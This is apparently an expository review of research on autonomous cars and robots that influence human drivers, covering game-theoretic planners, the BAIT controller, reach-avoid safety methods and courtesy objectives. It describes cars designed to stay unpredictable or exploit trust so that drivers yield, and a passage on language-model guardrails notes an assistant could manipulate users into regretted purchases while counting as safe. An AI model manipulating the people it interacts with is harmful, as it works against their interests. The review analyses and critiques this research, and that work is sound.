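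Suppose a car stops for pedestrians 60% of the time, and a pedestrian steps out only after seeing it stop in more than half of their encounters. After five encounters, 32% of pedestrians will have seen it drive on more often than stop, so they will wait even though it usually stops. If the car stops 90% of the time, only about 1% will wait. In the paper's driving study, cars with less random strategies did better with people.

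The two results are compatible because they depend on what people would learn about the car. In the decay study, the car's objective was to make drivers yield while avoiding collisions. A driver who learned how high a priority it gave to avoiding collisions had a reason to push ahead, so the car benefited from drivers' uncertainty about that priority. A car that stops for pedestrians and is designed to let them cross without delay benefits when they know this.

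Cooper and colleagues found a way to discourage exploitation that depends on being understood. Their second car followed the right-of-way rules until someone took its turn. In the next round it drove onto the bridge and stayed there for 18 seconds, which left that person with at most 2 cents. It then went back to cooperating if the person did. To choose the punishment, the car solved

maximise the car's reward, subject to the person's reward ≤ 2 cents,

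assuming that the person would give a best response. The cap matters because without it the best plan for the car was to take the bridge first every time. The harshest possible punishment, blocking the person forever, would have hurt the car too.

Of the 31 people who took this car's turn at least once, 14 never did so again, whereas all 16 who took the cautious car's turn did it again (p = 0.0016). The other 17 repeated it, though most stopped after a few punishments. The car also sounded its horn when someone took its turn and throughout the punishment, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of the honking. The researchers had noticed that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car behaved that way.

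### Sixty encounters with the same car

In the main test of the unified framework, 20 people drove beside three versions of an autonomous car. One used the leader-follower planner, the second added random noise to that planner's actions, and the third used the unified framework. Each person met each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, which made 180 trials per person. As in the decay study, the car's reward was higher when the person drove more slowly and lower if the two cars collided.

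Sagheb and colleagues report that all three cars slowed people or made them yield at first. People found ways around the leader-follower and noisy cars, but the unified car was still crossing the intersection ahead of them at the end. Averaged over all trials, people made less progress with the unified car than with either of the others, both at the intersection and on the highway (p < 0.001 for each comparison). They also had fewer collisions with the unified car at the intersection, but on the highway it collided about as often as the noisy car.

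The comparison with the noisy car shows that small random variations in driving aren't enough to preserve influence. But the unified planner's behaviour may also vary randomly, because POMCPOW searches by random sampling and can choose differently in two identical situations. These differences may be much larger than the noisy car's, such as merging one day and waiting the next. The experiment doesn't show how much of the planner's success came from anticipating adaptation and how much from varying its manoeuvres.

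The main tests again use trials rather than people as the unit of analysis. Their 599 degrees of freedom correspond to 600 trials in each setting, but those trials came from only 20 drivers. The tests also compare overall averages, whereas a claim about *maintaining* influence requires comparing how the three cars' influence changed from the early trials to the late ones. The paper's example paths support that claim but are only illustrations.

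The survey results don't have the first problem, because each person gave one set of ratings per car. People said they changed their driving more for the unified car than for either of the others. They also found it harder to predict than the leader-follower car (p < 0.05) and the noisy one (p < 0.001). Sagheb and colleagues take this as a sign of success, since people can't plan around a car they can't anticipate, though a passenger or a regulator might disagree.

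### Balancing influence against trust

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, from July 2026, shares four authors with the 2022 study and treats unpredictability as a problem to manage. In its model, φ represents how the driver perceives the robot car, from 0 (assertive) to 1 (defensive), and this perception shapes the driver's strategy z. Drivers put more weight on progress if they think the car will back down, and more on safety if they expect it to push in.

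The car tracks both variables with a *particle filter*, which represents its belief as a set of weighted guesses. It keeps 20 guesses about φ and, for each, 50 guesses about z. The guesses about z move quickly and gain or lose weight according to what the driver does. The guesses about φ drift slowly and also depend on how the cars have moved. After a close, fast merge, for example, the car gives more weight to guesses that the driver sees it as assertive.

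The planner can then pursue either of two aims by minimising one of these costs:

influence cost = 0.8 · (1 − H)² + 0.2 · φ²

trust cost = 0.9 · H² + 0.1 · (1 − φ)²

H is the entropy of the driver's belief about whether the car will yield. It is 1 when the driver has no idea and close to 0 when the driver is nearly certain. With entropy in bits, the costs come out as follows:

| Driver's perception of the car | Influence cost | Trust cost |
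|---|---|---|
| Almost sure it is assertive (φ = 0.1) | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Unsure (φ = 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Almost sure it is defensive (φ = 0.9) | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Influence mode favours a driver who is unsure whether the car will push in over one who is convinced that it will. This is a strong assumption, and the best-response model implies the opposite, because a driver who is certain that the car will push in should make room for it.

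An adaptive version of the controller can switch between influence mode and trust mode from one encounter to the next. It uses influence mode if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if φ rises above 0.7, and trust mode otherwise. In both modes, the planner effectively rejects any manoeuvre with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge.

The controller plans only five one-second steps ahead, so it never simulates the next day's merge. In the invented example, a planner had to calculate beyond the current round to find that waiting was worthwhile. BAIT uses its cost terms and switching rule instead of planning that far ahead, which helps make it fast enough for a real car. The researchers ran it on a small electric vehicle that merged ahead of a human-driven one, and the driver kept yielding over repeated merges.

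In simulation, drivers made 1,958 units of progress against the trust mode and 1,534 against the influence mode, with the adaptive version in between. Against a car that was both assertive and easy to predict, they made about as much progress (1,963 units) as against the trust mode. The paper concludes that influence depends on how predictable the car is, not on whether the driver sees it as assertive or defensive.

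That conclusion mostly follows from how the researchers built the simulated driver. They programmed it to turn cautious whenever it was very unsure about the car, and aggressive whenever it had been fairly sure for several steps, even if it was sure the car would push in. They based these rules on earlier findings by Sagheb and colleagues, but those studies compared whole controllers and never tested whether a confident driver becomes aggressive towards an assertive car.

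The user study provides better evidence. Thirty people drove in the simulator and faced 20 merges by each version of the controller. With the trust mode, they got further as the encounters went on, another sign that people learn to exploit a car that gives way. They made significantly less progress against the adaptive version (p < 0.01), and about as little as against the influence mode (p = 0.811). Afterwards they rated each version on seven-point scales:

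| Median rating | Trust mode | Adaptive | Influence mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trusted this AV to behave safely" | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People trusted the adaptive version significantly more than the influence mode (p = 0.0128, against a corrected threshold of 0.0167). The paper describes this as preserving trust, but it is more accurate to say that the adaptive version reduced the damage that influence does to trust. Its median trust rating of 3 is below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not trust the car to behave safely. People were also as tense with the adaptive version as with the influence mode.

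All three cars in the user study were versions of BAIT, so the study can't show whether people would trust BAIT more than the unified car of Sagheb and colleagues. The predictable, assertive car was never tested with human drivers. Such a test would show whether a car has to be hard to predict to keep influencing drivers, or whether they would also keep yielding to one that merged assertively and in the same way every time.

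## Are the existing methods special cases of one framework?

Sagheb and colleagues claim that their framework gives lasting influence over drivers. They also argue that game-theoretic and latent-strategy methods are simplifications of it, and they give a short derivation for each. Both derivations start from the framework's model of the person, in which π_H turns the latent strategy z into an action, g_s updates z by the response rule φ, and g_l updates φ. Each then drops or fixes parts to obtain an existing method.

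### From the framework to the leader-follower game

Sagheb and colleagues obtain the leader-follower game by letting z stand for the robot's planned actions instead of a driving style and dropping φ. The driver's policy π_H(s, z) then becomes a best response to the plan. Since the robot knows its own plan, no part of the state is hidden, and the MOMDP becomes an ordinary MDP. The result is the nested optimisation of the leader-follower planner.

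The algebra works, but it assumes that the driver sees the car's whole plan before the car has carried out any of it. By default, a person in the framework observes only the robot's past actions. With the plan in view, the driver can brake for a merge that hasn't begun, rather than reacting to what the car has already done. Sagheb and colleagues describe this as a slight modification, but it gives the driver extra information, whereas a special case should only restrict what the general model allows.

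In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) call access to the robot's plan a very strong assumption, equivalent to reading the robot's mind. When they trained a car by trial and error beside a simulated driver who reacted to the car's plan, the same action in the same state could have different results under different policies, which an MDP doesn't allow. They worked around this by having the driver respond to a plan that the car computed as if the driver would hold a constant speed.

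The MDP in the derivation avoids this problem only if one "action" is a whole plan that the robot then carries out. Real planners revise the plan after every step, so the driver responds to a plan that the car may not follow. The robot must also know the driver's reward parameters θ, which it cannot observe in the framework's general setting. Because z stands for the plan and φ has been removed, the model cannot represent uncertainty about θ.

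### Simultaneous play is a different problem

Sagheb and colleagues use the same best-response formula for leader-follower games and for games in which both sides act at once. But putting the person's best response inside the robot's optimisation always gives the leader-follower solution. In a Nash equilibrium, the robot's action must also be a best response to the person's action, with that action held fixed.

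The difference can be large. In the earlier invented example, a driver responds to an intrusion of u by braking 0.75u. Suppose the car's reward is u + 2b − ½u², where b is the driver's braking. In the Nash calculation, the car treats b as fixed and chooses u = 1, the driver brakes by 0.75, and the car receives a reward of 2. A car that leads accounts for the extra braking it will cause, so it chooses u = 2.5 and receives 3.13. The driver's reward falls from −0.38 to −2.34.

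Sagheb and colleagues list the method of Schwarting and colleagues among their examples, but that method solves for a Nash equilibrium, so the derivation doesn't cover it. A designer could still put the Nash solution into the framework by fixing the driver's braking at 0.75, but would have to solve the game first to find that number.

People reach Nash equilibria in some physical tasks. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009), pairs of people played movement versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game, and most pairs ended at Nash solutions. When one person played both sides, one with each hand, they found cooperative solutions instead. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that assists wrist movements while estimating the person's cost function. For a typical participant,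 the estimates settled in about 20 seconds.

Which equilibrium people reach can depend on how fast the machine adapts. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) asked 20 people to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's hand movements and on the hidden actions of a machine with a different goal. When the machine adjusted slowly, play settled at the Nash equilibrium. When it adjusted fast, play settled at the equilibrium with the person as leader, because a machine that reacts almost at once is in effect a follower.

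In another experiment, with 20 different people, the machine tried slightly different rules for reacting to the person and kept moving towards rules that lowered its own cost. It never estimated the person's cost function. Play shifted to the machine's best outcome, which was worse for the person, although people were still responding optimally to what they experienced. A designer therefore can't always choose the human model g before the robot's algorithm, because the algorithm helps determine which g is right.

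### From the framework to latent strategies

For latent-strategy methods, Sagheb and colleagues hold φ constant and apply the QMDP approximation, so the robot plans as if it will learn z and φ at the next step. The robot then treats its single best guess at both as true and solves an ordinary MDP.

QMDP and acting on the most likely driver type are separate approximations, because QMDP on its own still averages over the robot's belief. Suppose the car has one chance to merge and assigns a 60% probability to the driver being attentive. With the earlier numbers, merging is worth 2.35 if the driver is attentive and −6.1 if the driver is distracted. The average is −1.03, so a car using QMDP waits. A car that acts on the most likely type treats the driver as attentive and merges.

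LILI, the method of Xie and colleagues, fits the derivation fairly well. Its encoder gives one prediction of z, and it learns one response rule for everyone. But even LILI learns from the rewards it actually receives, rather than planning as if z were about to be revealed. Training can therefore in principle favour a way of merging that makes its next prediction more accurate, if the better prediction increases later rewards.

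RILI fits the derivation less well, although Sagheb and colleagues also cite it as an example. Parekh and Losey allow the response rule to change, and treat it as constant only over the few recent interactions from which they infer it. Their encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the policy uses both. The derivation is closer to the version of RILI in their performance bound, which omits the standard deviation to simplify the analysis.

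Sagheb and colleagues also say that their simulations agree with the derivations, because the unified robot outperformed both older kinds of robot. But outperforming a method doesn't show that the method is a special case.

### One hidden variable or two?

The long-term dynamics g_l, which let φ change, are what Sagheb and colleagues add to earlier models. Yet a designer can merge the two hidden variables into one. Let w = (z, φ), and let G apply g_s and g_l together:

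a_H = π_H(s, w)

next w = G(s, a_R, a_H, w).

G never changes, so this is a static model with a single latent variable, and it predicts the same behaviour as the dynamic model. Conversely, any model with one latent variable fits the framework if φ is empty, so the two forms can represent the same people.

The earlier driver who tires of giving way can count as dynamic or static, depending on how the designer labels the driver's shrinking reward gap. The driver is dynamic if the designer calls the gap φ, and static, following a fixed rule, if the designer calls it z, but the car faces the same problem in both cases.

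The older methods therefore fail because they lack memory, not because they hold φ fixed. A latent variable with fixed dynamics could supply that memory. The leader-follower planner carries no information from one encounter to the next, so it can't anticipate a driver who adapts. LILI in its standard form predicts z from the last interaction alone, so it can't follow a grievance that builds up over ten interactions.

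The split can still be useful because it builds in the assumption that some things about a driver change quickly and others slowly, which leaves the robot less to learn and compute. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* keeps the two variables separate because a filter that tracked them jointly would needlessly re-evaluate the slow one at every quick update. As Sagheb and colleagues define the variables, the split also restricts the model. The next φ doesn't depend directly on z, so two drivers who act identically but in different moods must learn the same thing from a merge.

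### What does so general a framework rule out?

If the designer may choose any z, φ, g_s and g_l, the framework can fit almost any behaviour. In the extreme case, z is a record of everything that has happened so far, and π_H is any rule for turning that record into an action. No observation of how a driver reacts could contradict a model this flexible, though observations could contradict a specific version, such as one in which drivers turn aggressive after four merges in six encounters. The unified car slowed down 20 participants, which supports its planner and its version of the model much more than it supports the framework as a whole.

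Sagheb and colleagues call the framework a principled starting point and don't defend it as a theory of human behaviour. They say designers can derive approximations from it when the full problem is too hard, and researchers can use it to compare methods fairly.

The stronger part of this answer is its comparison of how each method treats z, φ and the robot's uncertainty, which reveals differences that the methods' names hide, such as the one between LILI and RILI. The claim that the methods approximate the full problem is less convincing, because neither the One-Step drone's bonus for keeping people uncertain nor BAIT's cost terms for the driver's beliefs follow from that problem. Sagheb and colleagues also don't work out how much reward a robot loses with each simplification, which a designer would need to know to choose between them.

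The idea of deriving many methods from one problem is also older. In 2017, Nikolaidis and colleagues started from a two-player game and sorted five of their own methods by whether the robot knows the human model, whether its actions affect what the person does, and whether the robot and the person work as equal partners.

One of those five already had a response rule that changes because of the robot. Its model assumes that people respond to the robot's last action according to their own reward function but, as they see the results, adopt the robot's reward function with some probability. A robot that plans with this model can teach people by failing on purpose. Sagheb and colleagues write that game-theoretic approaches assume people will always react in the same way, but this one doesn't.

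### Methods that the paper does not derive

The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, in which a person may switch to the robot's plan after a disagreement, fits the framework better than either of the derived families. It is itself an influence MOMDP and predates the unified one by years. In this model, z consists of the person's current plan and the robot's last k actions, and φ is the person's adaptability, which stays constant. The robot keeps a full belief about φ, so the method needs neither a single best guess nor QMDP.

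The information-gathering car of Sadigh and colleagues fits the framework only partly. The driver's type can be treated as a constant φ, but the car is rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about that type, while reward in the framework depends only on what happens on the road.

Bayesian persuasion is harder to fit into the framework. In Peng and colleagues' method, the car announces a signalling rule, which specifies what it will do in each circumstance, and the driver uses that rule to interpret each nudge. In the MOMDP, the person can respond only to what the robot has done, not to what it would have done in other circumstances.

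A designer could get round this by making the car announce a rule as its first action, storing the rule in s, and forbidding later actions that break it. The car would then have to choose its first action from every possible signalling rule. Peng and colleagues object that MOMDP methods need too much computation and rest on strong assumptions about people. Their own method needs less computation partly because it assumes the driver's trust is known and fixed, so it doesn't have to track the kind of hidden change that the MOMDP was designed to track.

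Some planners guard against the worst a person might do by maximising the lowest reward the robot could get instead of the average. A car using such a planner would wait even for a driver who almost always yields, because going first could cause a collision.

People who plan strategically in return pose a deeper problem, because the framework treats π_H, g_s and g_l as fixed functions that the robot can plan against. A driver who works out how the car's planner will respond, and who would change strategy if the manufacturer changed the planner, has no such fixed function. A designer can allow for a limited amount of this reasoning, as Sagheb and colleagues did with a simulated driver who switches between following and leading. But if each side plans by predicting the other's plan, the robot has to solve the full game that the human model was meant to replace. Chasnov and colleagues point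 out that a person could counter their machine by reasoning one level higher, and the machine could then do the same, without end. They didn't see this happen, possibly because people and machines both have limited computing power.

### The assumptions side by side

The families differ in what they assume about people as well as in how they compute a plan:

| Method family | How rational is the person? | Does the robot know their reward? | What does the person observe? | Does the person adapt? | Data needed | Solver |
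|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower game | Fully, when planning | Yes, learned in advance | The robot's whole plan | No | Demonstrations of driving | Nested optimisation |
| Simultaneous game | Fully | Partly; the robot estimates selfishness | The scene | Selfishness can vary | Recorded merges | Both sides' optimality conditions |
| Information gathering | Noisily | Yes, for each type | The robot's whole plan | No | Demonstrations and a list of types | Gradient search with an information bonus |
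| Bounded-memory adaptation | Not modelled | Not needed | The robot's last k actions | Yes, with a fixed probability | A list of plans | MOMDP solver |
| Latent strategy (LILI, SILI, RILI) | Not modelled | Not needed | The last interaction | Yes; only RILI lets the rule change | Thousands of interactions | Reinforcement learning |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Not modelled | Not needed | The scene | Yes, within a game | Recordings of people together | Conservative Q-learning |
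| Exploiting trust | Fully, given their beliefs | Yes | The robot's past actions | They learn the robot's aims | The person's prior | MDP that includes beliefs |
| Bayesian persuasion | Fully, given their beliefs | Yes | The announced rule and the signal | No | The person's prior and trust | Formula |
| Unified framework | Designer's choice | Not necessarily | Past states and actions | Yes, at two speeds | Rules for how people change | Search by simulation |
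| BAIT | Noisily | Inferred while driving | The robot's past driving | Yes, at two speeds | Rules for how people change | Particle filter and sampling |

### When the human model is wrong

Many of these methods infer a reward function from behaviour by assuming that people are noisily rational. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how wrong the inferred reward can be if that assumption is slightly off. They show that when actions are continuous, as in steering, for any set of recorded actions there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true θ is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the maximum squared distance between any two values of θ. This worst case is contrived, because the person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the recording.

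The researchers also prove a more hopeful result:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour,

where c measures how sharply the probability of an action curves as θ changes. Halving the error in the human model then halves the bound. This needs a condition that holds, roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Some simple navigation problems break the condition. But in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and with recordings of people, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

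The result from Hong and colleagues is reassuring about inference, but less so about influence. They assume that the data determine θ uniquely, which may not hold because β and the size of the reward can trade off against each other. They bound the error in θ rather than the robot's loss, because in some environments a small error in the reward leads to very different behaviour.

Biases cause more predictable failures. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100. If reward is just money, the Boltzmann model predicts that at least half of people will gamble, whatever the value of β. Kwon and colleagues instead used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort probabilities and treat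 gains and losses differently. In their user studies, it predicted people's choices more accurately than the Boltzmann model did.

A designer may not need to model a person's bias exactly. In one comparison in *Human irrationality* (2021), simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, while the robot assumed that they gave less weight to later rewards. In another, the people gave less weight to later rewards, while the robot assumed that they looked only a few steps ahead. In both comparisons, the robot inferred the reward better than when it assumed the people were noisily rational.

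Overestimating how much thought people put into an interaction can be worse than underestimating it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compared robots that assume a person is simply pursuing a goal with robots that assume the person is deliberately teaching them. Robots guessed the person's reward less accurately when they wrongly assumed teaching than when they failed to recognise it. Even when people were teaching, the robot that assumed so did slightly worse, though not significantly.

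A robot that acts to change a person's beliefs wastes effort if the person isn't learning from its actions. Losey and Sadigh suggest that a robot unsure how people learn should start by assuming that they learn quickly, because it then expects a small hint to be enough.

Wrong assumptions about adaptation may become apparent only after many encounters, as when drivers stopped yielding to the leader-follower car. They may also make a robot too cautious, as when LILI kept reaching for the middle block.

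A wrong model can also produce a good plan. Swamy and colleagues simulated a three-lane road on which trucks block the centre and right lanes ahead of a robot car. The car does best by merging left in front of a human driver, who has to make room. Swamy and colleagues compared the leader-follower model with a neural network that predicts the driver's plan without assuming a reward function. They first trained both models on examples of people driving alone.

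When the simulated driver matched the leader-follower model, the car using that model merged in front from the start. The model assumed that the driver wanted to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would brake. The network's training data had no examples of a driver reacting to another car, so it predicted no reaction and the robot car waited. Gathering more data while driving didn't help, because the car never tried to merge and so collected no examples of drivers making room. The network performed as well as the leader-follower model only when the researchers trained it on examples from the best possible policy, and it needed about ten times as much data. Model-free reinforcement learning performed worse even with several orders of magnitude more data.

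Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in eight ways that broke the leader-follower model. One driver had blind spots, one looked only a single step ahead, and one wanted to stay in front of the robot car. The leader-follower model still did better at first, and the network never overtook it, partly because the model's wrong prediction offset the planner's short horizon. The model predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so the planner merged. With a correct prediction, the planner would have held back, because it didn't look far enough ahead to see that merging earned more over the whole drive. The researchers warn that these two errors could combine badly in another task. They also measured success by the robot's reward alone, so pushing in front of a driver who wanted to stay ahead counted as a good result.

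## How can influence be kept safe and in the person's interest?

When an autonomous car merges assertively in front of a human driver, the driver may not brake, and the cars could collide. If the driver does brake as predicted, the car benefits but leaves the driver worse off. A better model of the driver reduces the risk of collision but can make this second problem worse, because it helps the car influence the driver more effectively.

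### Guarding against a response that doesn't come

Control engineers often treat the first risk as a *reach-avoid game*. The robot has to reach a target, such as being fully in the left lane, without ever entering a failure state, such as a collision. The engineers plan as if the person will do everything possible to prevent this. If the robot can succeed in that case, it can succeed whatever the person does.

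Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, start from the standard equation for the value of such a game:

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over u_R of max over u_H of V(next x) } }.

Here x is the state, and u_R and u_H are the robot's and the person's actions. The function g is positive only in failure states, and l is zero or negative only in target states. At each step the robot picks the action that minimises V, assuming that the person will then choose the action that maximises it. The inner min lets the robot stop once it reaches the target, and the outer max makes V positive if the robot fails at any point on the way. From any state where V is zero or less, the robot has a strategy that reaches the target safely.

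A robot that plans against an unrestricted opponent becomes very cautious. Suppose a robot car needs three seconds to merge, and the driver behind it is 10 metres back at the same speed. A driver who accelerated at 3 metres per second squared throughout would close 13.5 metres, so the car can't commit to the merge. If the car could safely assume that the driver won't exceed 1 metre per second squared, the driver would close at most 4.5 metres and the car could merge.

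Pandya and colleagues use predictions to narrow the worst case in this way. In their method, SLIDE, a neural network takes the robot's plan for the next two seconds and predicts several ways the person might behave over the next second, with a probability for each. SLIDE drops the behaviours below a chosen probability, works out the range of actions likely under the remaining behaviours, and lets the opponent choose anything in that range. If the robot reaches for a bottle and the network predicts that the person will turn to a mug instead, the opponent can no longer lunge for the bottle.

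The predictions change as the robot observes the person, so the state of the game must include the robot's belief as well as both arms' positions. This state has 39 dimensions, too many to solve the game exactly, so the researchers trained the robot with reinforcement learning against a simulated opponent confined to the predicted range.

In their simulation, a robot arm and a human arm each reached for one of two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person guessed the robot's goal and switched to the other type of object if both seemed to be after the same type. Each method had 1,000 trials:

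| Robot's method | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Full worst case, no predictions | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predictions that ignore the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was about a quarter faster than the next best method. It had 19 collisions and the full worst-case method had 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But every method had some collisions, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning only approximates the solution to which the guarantee applies.

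Much of SLIDE's advantage seems to come from predicting when the robot's plan won't influence the person. On a scale where the arm's full range of action is 20, SLIDE left the opponent a range of about 7 while the person kept to one goal, compared with 12 for predictions that ignored the plan. Around the moments when the person changed goals, the two ranges were almost the same, at 13 and 14.

The researchers also tested SLIDE with people who didn't fit its predictions. It collided in 1.8% of trials with a stubborn person who never changed goals. In one example, it first tried to make the person switch, then backed off and took a different object. With a person who always went for whatever object the robot seemed to be heading for, it collided in 3.8% of trials. The paper doesn't give the full worst-case method's result with this second person, so it is hard to tell how much relying on predictions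 reduced safety. All the people were simulated, and the network had learned from data generated by the same switching rule used in the main test, so real people may not change goals as readily.

### When the predictions rule out too much

SLIDE relies on an assumption that *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the *inference hypothesis*. This hypothesis requires that, before a person does something, the robot already gives at least a minimum probability to some type of person who might do it.

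In Hu and colleagues' example, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The modelled Segway is up to four times as fast as the pedestrian but can move in only one direction across the road. When the probability of "Segway" drops below the threshold, the car stops guarding against Segway speeds, and it starts again if the probability recovers. Tian and colleagues' safety monitor also became more or less cautious as its belief changed, but it didn't plan for future changes in that belief. Hu and colleagues' car does, so it is prepared for an opponent who walks slowly at first and speeds up once the car has become less cautious.

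The car can also act to make its opponent reveal its type. In one simulated run, the opponent hid its type by alternating between the two styles of movement. The car steered left, and the opponent responded by moving in a direction that a Segway couldn't take. This showed that the opponent was a pedestrian, so the car steered right and passed in front.

The researchers could solve the game to high accuracy for a simplified version of the crossing. Over 1,000 trials, their car had no failures and took 4.73 seconds on average. A car that always guarded against both types was just as safe but took 6.27 seconds, and one that trusted its best guess took 4.49 seconds but failed 11% of the time. The researchers then let the person act like a type that the car considered as little as 5% likely, below the 20% threshold. Their car failed in 3.3% of these trials, while the car that always guarded against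 both types still had no failures.

The trade-off was starker in a larger version, which they could solve only approximately. Against an adversary free to break the inference hypothesis, their car failed in 36.4% of trials and the always-guarded car in 8.1%, although the always-guarded car failed or ran out of time in 84%. With a noisily rational person, their car failed in only 0.5% of trials, compared with 5.2% for the always-guarded car. Narrowing the worst case therefore makes failure less likely with ordinary people but more likely with people who do what the car has all but ruled out. The designer has to choose the threshold, and a car can be confident in a wrong inference, as it was with the driver who was neither attentive nor distracted.

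### From robots to language models

In the doctoral thesis *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya (2025) combines safe control with research on influence and argues that robots can also use influence to make an encounter safer. The thesis covers influence on people's actions, goals and strategies, but only within a single interaction, so it leaves out drivers who learn over repeated encounters to exploit a cautious car.

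The thesis also extends the approach to language models, which Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe in more detail. Most guardrails for language models look for harmful text and block it. But if a model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to answer may cause the crash. Pandya and colleagues instead define failure by what happens in the world. For a shopping assistant, failure might mean that the user's bank balance falls below their monthly living costs. The value of a situation is

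V = max over policies of min over time of ℓ(state),

where ℓ measures the distance from failure and is negative once failure occurs. If V is zero or more, some sequence of outputs keeps the user safe. A trained monitor checks each proposed output and, if it would lead out of this safe region, replaces it with one from a fallback policy.

In one of the three simulated settings, a language model advises a human driver. The model can affect the car only through the driver's response, so this is another underactuated system. The guardrail therefore has to learn which advice leads to safe driving. Across driving, online shopping and driver assistance, guardrails trained on outcomes detected danger more accurately than those trained on text, with no loss in task performance.

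These guardrails protect people only from the failures a designer lists. A shopping assistant could talk someone into purchases they regret and still count as safe, as long as the person's balance stayed above the limit. A car can also pass every collision test while making the same driver late each morning.

### Giving weight to the other driver

If the objective contains only the car's reward, it does not favour a gentle merge over one that makes the driver brake hard when both earn the car a reward of 3. The leader-follower planner contains the driver's reward function, but uses it only to predict what the driver will do. It could calculate exactly how much a merge reduces the driver's reward and give that loss no weight.

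Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add the driver's inconvenience to what the car minimises:

car's total cost = own cost + λ × max{0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative}.

The weight λ sets how courteous the car is. Suppose a tight merge has a cost of 0 for the car and adds 3 to the driver's cost, a roomier merge has a cost of 1 for the car and adds 1 to the driver's, and merging behind the driver has a cost of 2.5 for the car and adds nothing to the driver's. The car makes the tight merge if λ is below 0.5, makes the roomier one if λ is between 0.5 and 1.5, and merges behind if λ is above 1.5. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, cars likewise left larger gaps as λ rose, and a courteous car merged behind when the driver was going faster.

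The "alternative" is a baseline, and the researchers consider three: the robot car isn't there, it does whatever is best for the driver, or it carries on as before. The choice of baseline changed what the courteous car did when a driver wanted to turn right in front of it as it approached. Under the third baseline, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the car added no inconvenience by going first, and it did. Under the other two, it braked and let the driver turn.

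Sun and colleagues argue that penalising the car for the driver's whole cost would make it too conservative, because the car didn't cause all of that cost. But subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't change which plan is best. Only the cut-off at zero can change that, because it gives the car no credit for leaving the driver better off than the baseline. With the second baseline the driver can't be better off, so the courtesy term leads to the same choices as adding the driver's whole cost.

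The researchers also asked whether people drive courteously. They fitted cost functions to 100 recorded lane changes on a California highway and tested them on 53 others. The predicted paths were closer to what drivers did when the cost function included the courtesy term. This is reasonable evidence that the term helps predict driving, but weaker evidence that drivers are courteous, because they may leave room for their own safety in ways the model's simple safety term missed.

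People have tried a related objective in a driving simulator. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, had a robot car and a human driver start side by side, each needing to move into the other's lane before the road ended. The car maximised

w × (own reward) + (1 − w) × (driver's reward),

with w between 0 (selfless) and 1 (selfish). The researchers analysed 325 merges and counted how often each side failed to change lanes in time:

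| w | Driver failed | Car failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Drivers merged significantly sooner with the w = 0.6 car than with the selfish one (p < 0.05). The selfless car had the worst results for both itself and the drivers. Its objective didn't depend on which lane it was in, so it drifted between equally good plans, and drivers couldn't tell what it was doing. They also rated it the least considerate.

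The failure rates for w = 0.6 and w = 1 differ by only a few merges, and w affected the car's predictions of the driver as well as its goal. The planner chose the pair of actions that was best for the combined reward and assumed that the driver would take the action chosen for them. The selfish car's plans therefore relied on the driver working towards the car's goal. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its worse results may come from that bad prediction rather than from selfishness itself.

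### Openness and limits on influence

A robot can also announce a rule for how it will signal and keep to it, as in Bayesian persuasion. This prevents it from lying about the rule, but in the intersection example the car still got all of the benefit.

Another remedy is to limit influence. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) defines courtesy as not interrupting the other driver's plan. It predicts the driver's behaviour with and without the robot car, and penalises the car for the KL divergence between the two predictions. The penalty applies to helpful changes as well as harmful ones. Sun and colleagues' version would not penalise a car for moving aside so that someone can speed up, but it depends more on knowing what the driver wants.

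### When influence changes what people want

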